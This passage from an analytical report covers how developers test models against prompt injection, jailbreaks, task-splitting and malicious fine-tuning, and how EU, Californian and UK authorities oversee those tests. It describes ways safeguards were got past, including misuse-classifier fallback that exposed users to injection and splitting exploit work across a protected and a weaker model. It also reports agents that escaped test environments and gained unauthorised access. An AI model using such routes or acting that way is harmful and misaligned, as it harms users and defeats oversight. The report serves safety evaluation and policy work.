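after 15 attempts, and the measured rate was 4.8%. After ten attempts, the prediction is 3.9% and the measured rate 3.6%. Independence therefore overstates the danger only slightly, unlike in CAISI's repetition experiment, where it failed badly. The successes against Opus 5 can't all have come from one weak scenario either. One scenario out of 37 could raise the average to 2.7% at most, however many attempts the attacker made.

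An attacker who fails against Opus 5 still has reason to try again with a different text. The first attempt succeeds 0.4% of the time, and each of the last five attempts raises the overall chance of success by an average of about 0.24 percentage points.

In July, Anthropic reported an attack success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts for Opus 5. By September the rate had risen to 4.8% because the test had become harder. Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, so more than a third of the attacks were new. It had also started running the benchmark with its misuse classifiers and fallback switched on, but these probably had little to do with the increase, since falling back to an older model did not raise success rates on this benchmark.

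In the 2025 competition, attacks succeeded most often against agents with specialised tools, but none of the benchmark's attacks on such agents succeeded against Fable 5.1. Its attack success rate after 15 attempts was 0.3% for coding and 4.1% for agents that operate a computer through its screen.

Anthropic's comparison excludes models that participants attacked in the competitions, because participants tailored their attacks to those models and would make them look worse than newer ones. This makes the comparison fairer, but it also means that every model in it faced only attacks written for other models, whereas a criminal can write one for the model a victim uses.

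### A stronger attacker in the coding test

Because the benchmark is a static test, Anthropic also uses Shade, an automated attacker made by Gray Swan that learns from models' responses to improve its attacks. Gray Swan trains Shade against earlier Claude models in 40 coding scenarios, then runs it against the newest models in the same scenarios without further training. Shade makes 200 attempts at each scenario, or 8,000 per model.

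Gray Swan has since trained a stronger version for longer and on more diverse attacks. Anthropic published the results for both versions. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded when the models used extended reasoning. The last column adds Anthropic's injection probes on tool results.

| Model | First attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
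| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

In July, Boris Cherny of Anthropic called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet" (quoted in Willison, 2026), based on the tests available when the model came out. Less than two months later, a new, better attacker raised the success rate of attempts to hijack Opus 5 from 2.68% to 90.93%.

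A rate of 90.93% would be a poor forecast for real use because Shade had practised on the test scenarios, while most real attackers don't know exactly what the victim's agent will be doing. Anthropic considers the new version a stress test and will use it as its main coding test.

The probes made a large difference for three of the models but hardly any for Sonnet 5. Anthropic offers no explanation, but the probes may mostly detect attacks that Sonnet 5 already resists. Even with probes on, the stronger attacker succeeded against Fable 5.1 at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

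The test also left out the action classifier that runs in Claude Code's auto mode, so the results don't show how many of the remaining attacks that classifier would have stopped.

### How a safeguard against misuse made injection easier

Sonnet 5 did much better than Fable 5.1 when the probes were off, which is odd because Sonnet 5 is the less capable model. Anthropic traces most of Fable 5.1's failures to its fallback system.

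In the coding test, Fable 5.1's cyberattack classifier flagged many requests even though the simulated user had no harmful intent. Each flagged request went instead to Claude Opus 4.8, along with the attacker's planted text. This older model was much easier to hijack.

With the stronger attacker and no probes, about 64% of requests went to the fallback model, Opus 4.8. All the successful attacks were on Opus 4.8, which implies that nearly nine out of ten attacks on it worked. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself, and none of those attacks succeeded. With the first attacker, all the successful attacks were again on Opus 4.8, which handled 95% of the requests and followed the planted instructions in 9.77% of them. Fable 5.1 answered 369 requests.

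The safeguard against misuse had therefore exposed legitimate users to prompt injection by third parties. Fallback is a sensible compromise against misuse because it spares legitimate users a refusal and limits the help that hostile users get. But an agent's resistance to injection depends on which model reads the text, and in this case the classifier often switched to the more vulnerable one.

The 2,826 requests are strong evidence that Fable 5.1 resists injection better than Opus 4.8, but they don't show that it would have resisted all 8,000 attempts. The classifier had already removed the requests that looked most like hacking, and the attacks in those requests may have been more effective. Testers would have to run Fable 5.1 on all the attempts with fallback switched off to find out. Anthropic now requires outside testers to keep its blocking classifiers on for security reasons, so only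 Anthropic could easily run this test.

Another reason Opus 4.8 did badly against Shade may be that Gray Swan trained Shade on earlier Claude models. Opus 4.8, the older fallback model, probably resembles those models more closely than Fable 5.1 does. That would help to explain why fallback did no harm on the Arena-based benchmark, which uses a fixed set of attacks from other people. One attack succeeded in the 1,653 runs that fell back (0.06%), and four succeeded in the 5,471 runs that Fable 5.1 handled itself (0.07%).

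In the coding test, the stronger attacker also hijacked Opus 5 and Fable 5 when they responded without fallback to another model, so fallback doesn't explain all the failures.

Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers affect one another. It could choose a fallback model that resists injection better, or make the misuse classifier less sensitive during ordinary coding work. Refusing flagged requests outright would also remove this weakness, but users could not then finish the legitimate work that fallback allows. Anthropic doesn't specify whether the user's task or the planted text set off the classifier. If planted text can set it off, an outsider has some influence over which model reads the attack.

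The problem could arise in other products. The cyber safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. To reduce the inconvenience, OpenAI lets ChatGPT and Codex users retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. If a user chooses to do so, any instructions planted in the material also go to the weaker model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 still has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, and it shares its underlying model with the less restricted Mythos 5.2. Injection tests of Fable 5.2 therefore also need to record which model answered.

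### Browser use with all safeguards on

Anthropic's best results come from agents that use a web browser. The browser test has 110 environments that Anthropic never uses in training, each with an attack that the agent is certain to encounter. Professional red-teamers developed the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic then made ten attempts per environment against each newer model, with the models running inside its product Claude Cowork.

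With the safeguards off, 29 of the 1,100 attempts on Fable 5.1 (2.64%) succeeded, in ten environments. None succeeded with auto mode on, which combines the probes and the action classifier. Auto mode also stopped every attack on Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. One attack on Fable 5 got through, after a fallback to Opus 4.8.

With the safeguards off, fallback again accounted for most of the successful attacks. Opus 4.8 took over in 11% of attempts on Fable 5.1, and about 17% of those attempts succeeded, making up 20 of the 29 successes. One more attack succeeded after a fallback to Opus 5, which handles requests that the biology classifier flags. The other eight succeeded against Fable 5.1 itself, a rate of about 0.9%. Fable 5.1 can therefore be hijacked, even though no attack succeeded against it in the coding test.

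The zero success rate with auto mode is encouraging, and it is more relevant to customers than the 2.64% because Claude Cowork always runs at least the probes. But the red-teamers wrote their attacks for an older model and could not revise them after seeing what auto mode blocked. Zero successes in 1,100 attempts would also be unsurprising if the true rate for these attacks were as high as 0.2%. The coding test left out the action classifier and used an attacker trained on the test scenarios, so the difference between 0% and 12.80% doesn't show that browsing is safer than coding.

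The probes don't always help. In Anthropic's computer-use test, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in two of 2,800 attempts both with and without them. For Opus 5 without reasoning, the probes lowered the attack success rate only from 3.57% to 3.29%, and the number of scenarios in which the model was vulnerable rose from four to five out of 14.

### Why scores from different cards rarely match

The safeguards running during a test can change the models' ranking as well as the rates. In the coding test with the stronger attacker, Sonnet 5 was the most resistant model without probes, and Fable 5.1 was the most resistant with them. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI on the Arena-based benchmark is harder to interpret for the same reason. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their injection probes, while Astra had some safeguards enabled. The lead might be larger if Gray Swan had tested both as finished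 products, but the effect of Astra's safeguards can't be separated from its result.

The number of attempts matters just as much. For Astra, OpenAI's 99.79% figure refers to individual requests, while its 8.5% figure is the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. Comparing the first figure with Anthropic's 1.0% for Fable 5.1 would wrongly suggest that Astra was more resistant.

Averages can differ even within a single card. Anthropic reports a 0.6% success rate for a single attempt on Fable 5 in the Arena-based benchmark. It also reports 1.13% for the runs that fell back to another model and 1.43% for those that didn't, and no weighted average of these two could be as low as 0.6%. Probably the first figure weights every scenario equally and the other two weight every run equally.

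Reasoning settings also make the results harder to interpret. The stronger coding attacker succeeded in 19.47% of attempts on Sonnet 5 with reasoning and 40.30% without it. On Opus 5, it succeeded more often with reasoning (90.93%) than without it (84.94%). Anthropic's earlier cards can't be used to check this, because Gray Swan later found that runs of Claude 5 models labelled "without thinking" had used reasoning. The default setting had changed, and the testers had not explicitly turned reasoning off. Customers can't turn reasoning off in Fable 5.1, so Anthropic tested that model only with reasoning.

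An attacker that has trained on the test scenarios will usually succeed more often than one that sees them for the first time. Shade had trained on the scenarios in the coding and computer-use tests. GPT-Red had not trained on the copy of the Arena it attacked, and OpenAI's newer models had the advantage of having trained against GPT-Red. Models that are equally easy to hijack may therefore get a low score in one of these tests and a high score in another.

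Developers' summaries tend to compare a model with its predecessors. In May 2025, Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* called Gemini 2.5 the company's most secure model family to date. Gemini 2.5 Pro later had the highest attack success rate of the 13 models in the Arena. Both can be true, since a model can improve on earlier versions and still be easier to attack than its competitors.

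A summary can also emphasise the most favourable of several tests. For Claude Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5, Anthropic highlighted the best result so far on a Gray Swan injection benchmark. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* pointed out that the same card showed the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injections. It objected that Anthropic had reported the decline quietly under a reassuring headline, and found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

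## Release tests for misuse, task splitting and malicious fine-tuning

Developers test whether an outsider can use prompt injection to turn an agent against its user, but they also need to know whether the user can get dangerous help. Their testers therefore act as determined customers, who can reword a refused request, start a new conversation or bring in another company's model. OpenAI and Anthropic publish many results on jailbreaks and far fewer on task splitting. The clearest public example of a fine-tuning test is the one OpenAI ran on its open-weight gpt-oss models before releasing them in August 2025.

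### Fixed prompts and persistent attackers

OpenAI tests its models with a fixed set of jailbreaks that GPT-Red and other automated attackers wrote to get past earlier GPT models. It switches off the production classifiers, so the test measures safety training alone. The table shows how often each model refused to give unsafe help. GPT-6 Luna is the fastest and cheapest model in the GPT-6 family.

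| Subject of the jailbreak | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% | 73.8% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% | 73.0% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% | 77.0% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% | 89.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 91.5% | 87.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's scores look alarming partly because OpenAI's test uses attacks designed to beat older models, including Sol. OpenAI warns that the scores don't represent ordinary traffic. Astra's scores may look too good, because OpenAI trained it to resist attacks of this kind. To check for this, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker that had supplied no training data.

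A model can also score well by refusing too much, and OpenAI suspects that Luna does. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested Astra with its safeguards running. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the share of harmless requests it blocked rose from 1% to 4.7%. The safeguards restrict security professionals more. Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that call for a demonstration exploit with its default safeguards, and 92% under Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's access programme for vetted defenders.

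OpenAI's multi-turn test uses attackers that read each answer and change their approach. An attacker gets n attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. A model that resists 99% of independent attempts would pass a 100-attempt test only 37% of the time. This strict standard suits dangerous information, because a user who gets the answer once doesn't need to ask again.

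Grader mistakes add up in the same way. If a model never gave unsafe help but the grader wrongly marked 0.5% of its replies as harmful, the model would pass a 100-attempt test only about 61% of the time. When OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6, it warned that large budgets make the score less stable and called the results directional. GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5, and Astra later did better than both. The Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence reduced this kind of error in its tests of three Claude models, reported in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), by showing every apparent success to five judge models and requiring at least four to agree.

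### The search for universal jailbreaks

OpenAI concentrates on universal jailbreaks because needing a new jailbreak for every step would make a long cyberattack too expensive.

Its monitors' error rates help explain why. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, OpenAI's monitors for GPT-5.6 flagged 94.8% of risky biology cases and 80.6% of risky cybersecurity cases. If the errors were independent, three risky cybersecurity requests in a row would all get past the monitors less than 1% of the time. With a universal jailbreak, the errors are not independent, because text that gets past the monitors once may get past them at every step.

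OpenAI's automated searches for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 processor, or about four weeks on a thousand of them. OpenAI then tried the best jailbreak from the searches on CyberGym, a benchmark in which models reproduce known software vulnerabilities.

With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.6% of the tasks without the jailbreak and 83.0% with it, so the jailbreak hardly reduced the model's ability. With the safeguards on, an attacker using the jailbreak could solve 10.0% of the tasks. OpenAI then strengthened the safeguards, and the rate fell to 0%.

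That zero applies to one jailbreak OpenAI already knew about. The company thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and tries to make them slow and expensive to find.

OpenAI reports using about 200,000 GPU-hours for one part of the automated search for Astra. The figure excludes the computing the attackers used, so it doesn't mean OpenAI searched less thoroughly. Jailbreaks from earlier rounds no longer produced working exploits, but further searches found new jailbreaks that got help with developing exploits. OpenAI added protections against these.

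### The UK AI Security Institute's results

Testers can also measure how hard it is to find a universal jailbreak by recording how long experts take. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) needed six hours to develop one against the cyber safeguards of GPT-5.5. According to OpenAI's system card for that model, the jailbreak produced prohibited content for every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including in multi-turn agentic tasks.

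OpenAI then made several updates to the safeguards, but the card doesn't describe those updates. UK AISI could not check whether the final version worked, because the version it received had a configuration problem. OpenAI reports that the final version blocked all the serious cyber jailbreaks that other outside testers had found and verified. Those results don't show that the updates also stopped UK AISI's jailbreak.

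OpenAI and UK AISI put GPT-5.6's safeguards through several rounds of attack and repair, and UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in cybersecurity in every round. OpenAI reports that these often took only hours to develop. Some worked throughout long agentic tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and seemed to leave the model's abilities intact. OpenAI worked to block each jailbreak before launch, but UK AISI expected further testing to turn up similar ones. Four private organisations also tested the safeguards over more than a month, and OpenAI says it dealt with everything they found.

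The UK AISI results suggest that more than a few weaknesses remained after 700,000 GPU-hours of searching. But UK AISI's testers had information that a criminal would lack. They could read the exact wording of OpenAI's policy and the monitor's reasoning, and they immediately saw how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. In earlier work on biosecurity, OpenAI had also given UK AISI unreleased prototypes and models without some of their guardrails, and had switched off some safeguards so that UK AISI could test others separately. This access helps testers find weaknesses before criminals do, but nobody knows how many hours an outsider would have needed.

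Expert time is still useful for comparing models. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in the effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. Xander Davies of the same institute reports a similar ratio in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), with the time needed to jailbreak some models rising from ten minutes to seven hours in six months. Jailbreaks for biological misuse took about five hours of work, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. GPT-5.5's six hours is therefore near the top of the range, though less than a working day.

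Davies found that every model tested was vulnerable. Differences in general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance, which suggests that the improvement came from developers' work on safeguards and that more capable models aren't automatically safe.

OpenAI reports that four private organisations found no jailbreak of Astra that met its severity criteria. Its account of Astra's jailbreak testing includes no result from UK AISI, which had broken the cyber safeguards of both previous models.

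### Anthropic's severity scale

The think tank CNAS (2026) expects jailbreaks to persist because no model generalises perfectly from its training data, although good defences can make them much harder. If so, developers need a way to separate serious jailbreaks from trivial ones. After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks, from CJS-0 (informative) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below.

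The level depends on four axes.

| Axis | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker gets nothing beyond existing tools | The jailbreak gives expert-level results or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets, tasks or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attack takes a lot of effort and skill with language models | The model does most of the work |
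| Discoverability | The technique takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted tester keeps it secret | It is already public or almost as easy to find |

The four scores add up to a provisional level. Anthropic can raise that level but cannot lower it. It can raise it if, for example, a narrow jailbreak reveals a serious new flaw in widely used software. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0, however easy the technique is to find and use.

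Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw made public in December 2021 in a common piece of software. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell at that time, when no other tool could, would have received a high rating. A jailbreak that finds it today rates zero, because every security scanner detects it.

Rating a jailbreak against the tools available at the time makes sense when a company is deciding how urgently to respond. But with this method, a model's safeguards can appear to improve simply because other companies' models have become more dangerous.

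Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1, Fable 5 or Opus 5. It does not expect its classifiers to be perfect, so less severe jailbreaks remain possible.

### Automated and outside tests of Fable 5.1

Anthropic's own automated attacker, rewind-attacker, is a language model that does not refuse requests. Anthropic instructs it to behave like a human tester who wants help with cyberattacks, and allows it 400 calls to the protected model. The attacker learns when a safeguard blocks it, and can then return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else.

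Each task takes place on an isolated computer and has a goal that software can check, such as encrypting a victim's files or copying data out of a network. An alarming answer counts only if the attack works. Anthropic runs the test eight times per model and uses another model to look for runs that reached the goal by cheating. Fable 5.1 resisted about as well as Fable 5. Anthropic had changed some of the tasks since its previous report, so it retested the older models to make the comparison fair.

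Outside testers had little success with most methods. 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and obtained nothing it could turn into a weapon. Gray Swan ran its Shade attacker on 24 code files with known vulnerabilities. Shade got Fable 5.1 to identify vulnerabilities, which Anthropic's policy allows, but not to produce a working exploit.

Gray Swan also had Shade seek answers to 100 harmful questions and 100 dual-use questions, whose answers have both legitimate and harmful uses. Shade got useful information for two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones. With only 100 harmful questions tested, the true success rate on such questions could still be as high as about 3%.

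### Trajectory Labs and the split tasks

Trajectory Labs, another company that Anthropic hired, produced the most informative results on decomposition attacks. Its testers spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests trying to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce exploits for publicly documented vulnerabilities. They found no universal jailbreak and never got a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, but they reported 11 candidate breaks across four tasks.

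Anthropic reviewed the transcripts. In one session, Fable 5.1 had found and fixed the vulnerability, which the company's policy allows. In the other ten, the testers had split the task into requests that the policy also allows. Six of those ten sessions produced no working exploit.

The remaining four each produced an exploit with the help of a second, less capable model. In three of them, the weaker model assembled the exploit from material that Fable 5.1 had supplied. In the fourth, Fable 5.1 did more of the work and ran the combined program when asked, but the weaker model supplied the decisive component.

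The testers had picked out these ten sessions as possible breaks, and Anthropic doesn't give the total number of sessions, so four out of ten isn't a success rate for decomposition attacks.

### Whether the safeguards failed

Anthropic thinks Fable 5.1 added little to these four exploits because the second model supplied the critical steps each time, each method worked only for its own task, and the testers had to do a lot of work by hand. It expects that less capable models could produce comparable results unaided.

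On this view, the classifiers worked as Anthropic designed them to. Anthropic's policy treats secure coding, debugging and education as benign, and the company wants the classifiers to let such requests through. Blocking these requests would also have obstructed honest programmers, which is the trade-off Sun and colleagues calculated. On Anthropic's severity scale, an attack that a weaker model could manage alone has no capability gain and rates CJS-0.

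That rating depends on an expectation that Anthropic doesn't report having tested. To measure uplift, the testers would have to give the weaker model the same tasks, with similar time and effort but no help from Fable 5.1. Anthropic would be right about these cases if the weaker model solved all four, but if it solved none, Fable 5.1 would have been essential to four working exploits.

Even if Anthropic is right, the result would not be very reassuring, because the vulnerabilities in this test were public and attackers would gain more from help with undocumented ones. A better test would use tasks that the weaker model consistently fails, as the best academic benchmarks for decomposition do.

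The statement that no exploit came from Fable 5.1 alone also does not cover the method under test, which combines a protected model with a weaker one.

Anthropic also argues that Fable 5.1 gives attackers no more help with cyberattacks than Opus 4.8, because its classifiers send flagged requests to that older model. The argument doesn't cover requests that the classifiers correctly let through, because Fable 5.1 answers those itself at full capability.

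Anthropic uses a stricter standard in its new test for influence operations, such as networks of fake citizens on social media. The test counts partial help as harmful even if the model stops before completing the task. The simulated users gradually reveal that they mean to deceive people, so the model can detect their intent. Fable 5.1 could not do so in the split tasks, so it is reasonable to blame the model less there, although a working exploit would do its victim the same harm.

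The fairest reading seems to be that the classifiers worked and another layer of defence, account monitoring, went untested. Anthropic doesn't report whether its monitoring would have connected the requests.

OpenAI has a similar gap. Its threat model for Astra includes users who combine permitted steps across sessions, accounts and products into a harmful workflow. But when OpenAI assesses a jailbreak, it first checks whether the technique gets the model to do something its policies should block. A split task made entirely of permitted requests would apparently fail that check and get no further assessment. OpenAI's reason for concentrating on universal jailbreaks doesn't apply to such a task either, since no step needs a jailbreak.

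For accounts it considers high-risk, OpenAI has made Astra refuse more requests and given its monitors more context. It also says Astra's safeguards handle context across conversations better than those of earlier models. These are sensible measures against task splitting, but OpenAI gives no success rate for split tasks in its announcement or in the card's account of jailbreak testing.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

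The second model in a decomposition attack can be an open-weight model with its refusals removed. Its developer has to estimate before release what an attacker could do with the weights. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss by taking the attacker's role.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the test in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and experience in training models. They trained gpt-oss to stop refusing, then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology the model could browse the web, and for cybersecurity it practised on hacking exercises.

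Most experiments on fine-tuning attacks stop once the model no longer refuses. A determined attacker could also train the model to improve its skills, and a test that only removes the refusals would miss that improvement.

The researchers compared the maliciously trained gpt-oss with existing models. It did worse than o3, a closed-weight OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" capability level in both areas. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models, but it did not substantially advance what was available. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

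The comparison was cautious in that OpenAI had trained its own model for harm but compared it largely with other open-weight models in their ordinary form, which made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them. But the test may have been too optimistic, because a worst-case test shows only the worst that the developer's own staff could achieve before release, and an attacker might later find better training methods or tools.

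The test also provides little evidence about how durable the safeguards are, because OpenAI assumed that an attacker could remove them and measured what the model could do without them. This assumption is sensible for open-weight models, since researchers have easily removed refusals in other experiments.

In arguing for the release of gpt-oss, OpenAI compared the help the model gives with what attackers can already get elsewhere, as Anthropic did in its argument about the split tasks. The comparison is fair for a single release, but many releases that each add a little danger could together add a great deal. A developer can avoid this problem by also setting a fixed limit, as OpenAI did when it compared gpt-oss with its "High" level.

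### Open-weight models since gpt-oss

Later in 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models for classifying text. OpenAI built them from gpt-oss without adding biology or cybersecurity data, so it relied on the earlier test.

There is less evidence about other developers. Dombrowski and colleagues found in 2025 that three large developers had published no such tests, but this finding predates Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon's Ergo. It is unclear whether either company ran a worst-case test. Outsiders can run one after the weights are public, but that is too late for the developer to decide against release.

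Ordinary jailbreak tests would be a poor substitute for testing what a model can do once its safeguards are gone. Davies found open-weight models about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones, but that figure only measures how easily the safeguards fail.

Repeating OpenAI's test on today's best open-weight models might give less reassuring results. Kimi K3.1 Pro roughly matches Fable 5.1 in overall score, and Anthropic judges that the model underlying Fable 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. A worst-case test could show whether Kimi can do the same.

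Developers of closed-weight models do part of such a test when they measure dangerous capabilities. Anthropic reports cybersecurity results for Mythos 5.1 with its safeguards off, and OpenAI had SecureBio test a "railfree" variant of GPT-5.6. These tests estimate what a user could do if every safeguard failed, but they don't include further training for harm. That omission matters less while customers can't fine-tune the newest models, but it would matter if somebody stole the weights.

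### Which failures the tests cover best

Developers currently test prompt injection best, with a benchmark that covers several companies' models, adaptive attackers and outcomes that software can usually check.

Release tests cover decomposition attacks least well. The tester has to follow the whole task, measure what the weaker model could have done alone and include the monitors that might connect the requests. Trajectory Labs' work on Fable 5.1 is valuable because it followed tasks through to a working exploit, but the published results don't include a baseline for the weaker model alone or tests with those monitors.

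Other developers could copy the fine-tuning test OpenAI ran on gpt-oss. They would need staff who can train a model to be as dangerous as possible, and they would have to be willing to delay or cancel a release if those staff succeed.

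## What laws, agreements and official bodies require before release

Developers choose most of their own release tests and decide what to do about the results. In the EU, a regulator can demand those results and, in an extreme case, order a model off the market. California requires large developers to publish their safety plans and risk assessments but lets them choose their tests. Government testers in Britain and the US can get unusually deep access to models under voluntary agreements with developers. None of these authorities has set a maximum attack success rate for models.

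| Authority | What it can ask for | What can follow from a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Test results, documents and access to the model | Required fixes, fines, restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| State of California | A public safety framework, risk assessments and incident reports | Penalties for breaking these duties, but not for a poor score |
| UK AI Security Institute and US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Whatever access the developer agrees to | Advice to the developer and further testing |

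### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, which the law calls models "with systemic risk". In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that these developers can use to show that they comply. According to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act, but will have more paperwork and less legal certainty.

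*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) includes a safety and security chapter, written by independent experts, that specifies four risks every signatory must examine: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; loss of human control; and manipulation of large numbers of people. For each risk, the signatory defines measurable levels and explains which it considers acceptable. It then runs state-of-the-art evaluations and allows a safety margin for weak tests and for safeguards that attackers might get around. It may release the model only if the risk is acceptable by these criteria.

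The Code names fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaking as examples of the pressure that safeguards must withstand. It doesn't name prompt injection or task splitting, though two general rules could cover them. Testers must match the skill of the people likely to misuse the model, who might well split up their tasks. They must also give the model the kind of tools and software it will have when deployed, which lets them test an agent against planted instructions.

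However, the Code covers only risks that could have a significant effect on the EU market and spread widely. A developer could reasonably argue that an email that hijacks one person's assistant is not such a risk. Developers may therefore have less legal reason to test for prompt injection than for the other attacks, although it is the one they currently test best.

Developers must also consider how they release a model when they judge whether a safeguard is robust enough. The developer of an open-weight model could hardly rely on refusals alone. It would probably have to show that the risk is acceptable without them, as OpenAI tried to do for gpt-oss.

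The appendices in *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the text, set out how to test a model. The evaluation team should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards, and at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. The developer must also have independent outsiders test the model, unless it is no riskier than one already assessed or the developer has searched early and found nobody qualified. After release, the developer must give some outside evaluators free access, and it normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

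By the time of release, the developer sends the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, a report with the test results and its reasons for releasing the model. The report includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. For its most capable models, the developer generally has to update the report every six months. If a model is involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, the developer must report this within five days of finding out.

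Developers only have to publish summaries, and only when this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can leave out commercial secrets and details that would help attackers. The AI Office may therefore know far more about a model's weaknesses than the public can learn from its system card.

### Enforcement in Europe

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can request information, examine a model and require a developer to reduce a risk. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

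The European Commission says it prefers technical talks with developers but can use formal powers if talks are not enough. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that if a developer offers commitments during a formal dialogue, the Commission can make them legally binding.

A poor test score doesn't automatically lead to a penalty. Developers set their own criteria for acceptable risk, so to impose one the AI Office would probably have to argue that the criteria or tests were inadequate, or that the developer had ignored them.

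Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for developers of models with systemic risk. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised this possibility publicly in connection with particular incidents.

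Those incidents happened during testing. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) describes how an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and how an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. In October, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies. They had voluntarily supplied documents, but the AI Office considered these insufficient. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had requested more information, including how the companies had changed their safety practices.

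It is unclear how far the Act applies before release. Lawyers quoted by Constantin argue that its research exemption covers testing, whereas the Code's drafters expected developers to manage risks during development too. If the lawyers are right, the AI Office could still assess a released model's test results but might have little power over how safely the developer ran the tests.

### California's disclosure law

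California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the successor to a stricter bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024.

California SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, assess those risks and publish transparency reports, according to its entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

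These duties concern catastrophic risk in general, and the law doesn't prescribe tests for prompt injection, task splitting or fine-tuning attacks. A developer could face a penalty for skipping a test it promised in its framework, but running the test and publishing the result meets that duty, even if the result is alarming. Because a vague promise is hard to break, developers have a reason to keep their frameworks vague.

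Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) calls the law a foundation with limited reach and questions whether disclosure is an adequate response to catastrophic risk. Disclosure at least lets outsiders find weaknesses in a company's reasoning, as they have with system cards.

### Testing by the British and American governments

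UK AISI and CAISI depend on developers' cooperation. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes its agreements with both as voluntary. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety chapter pointed out that UK AISI has no regulation to enforce. A developer can limit what these bodies test and can release a model despite a bad result.

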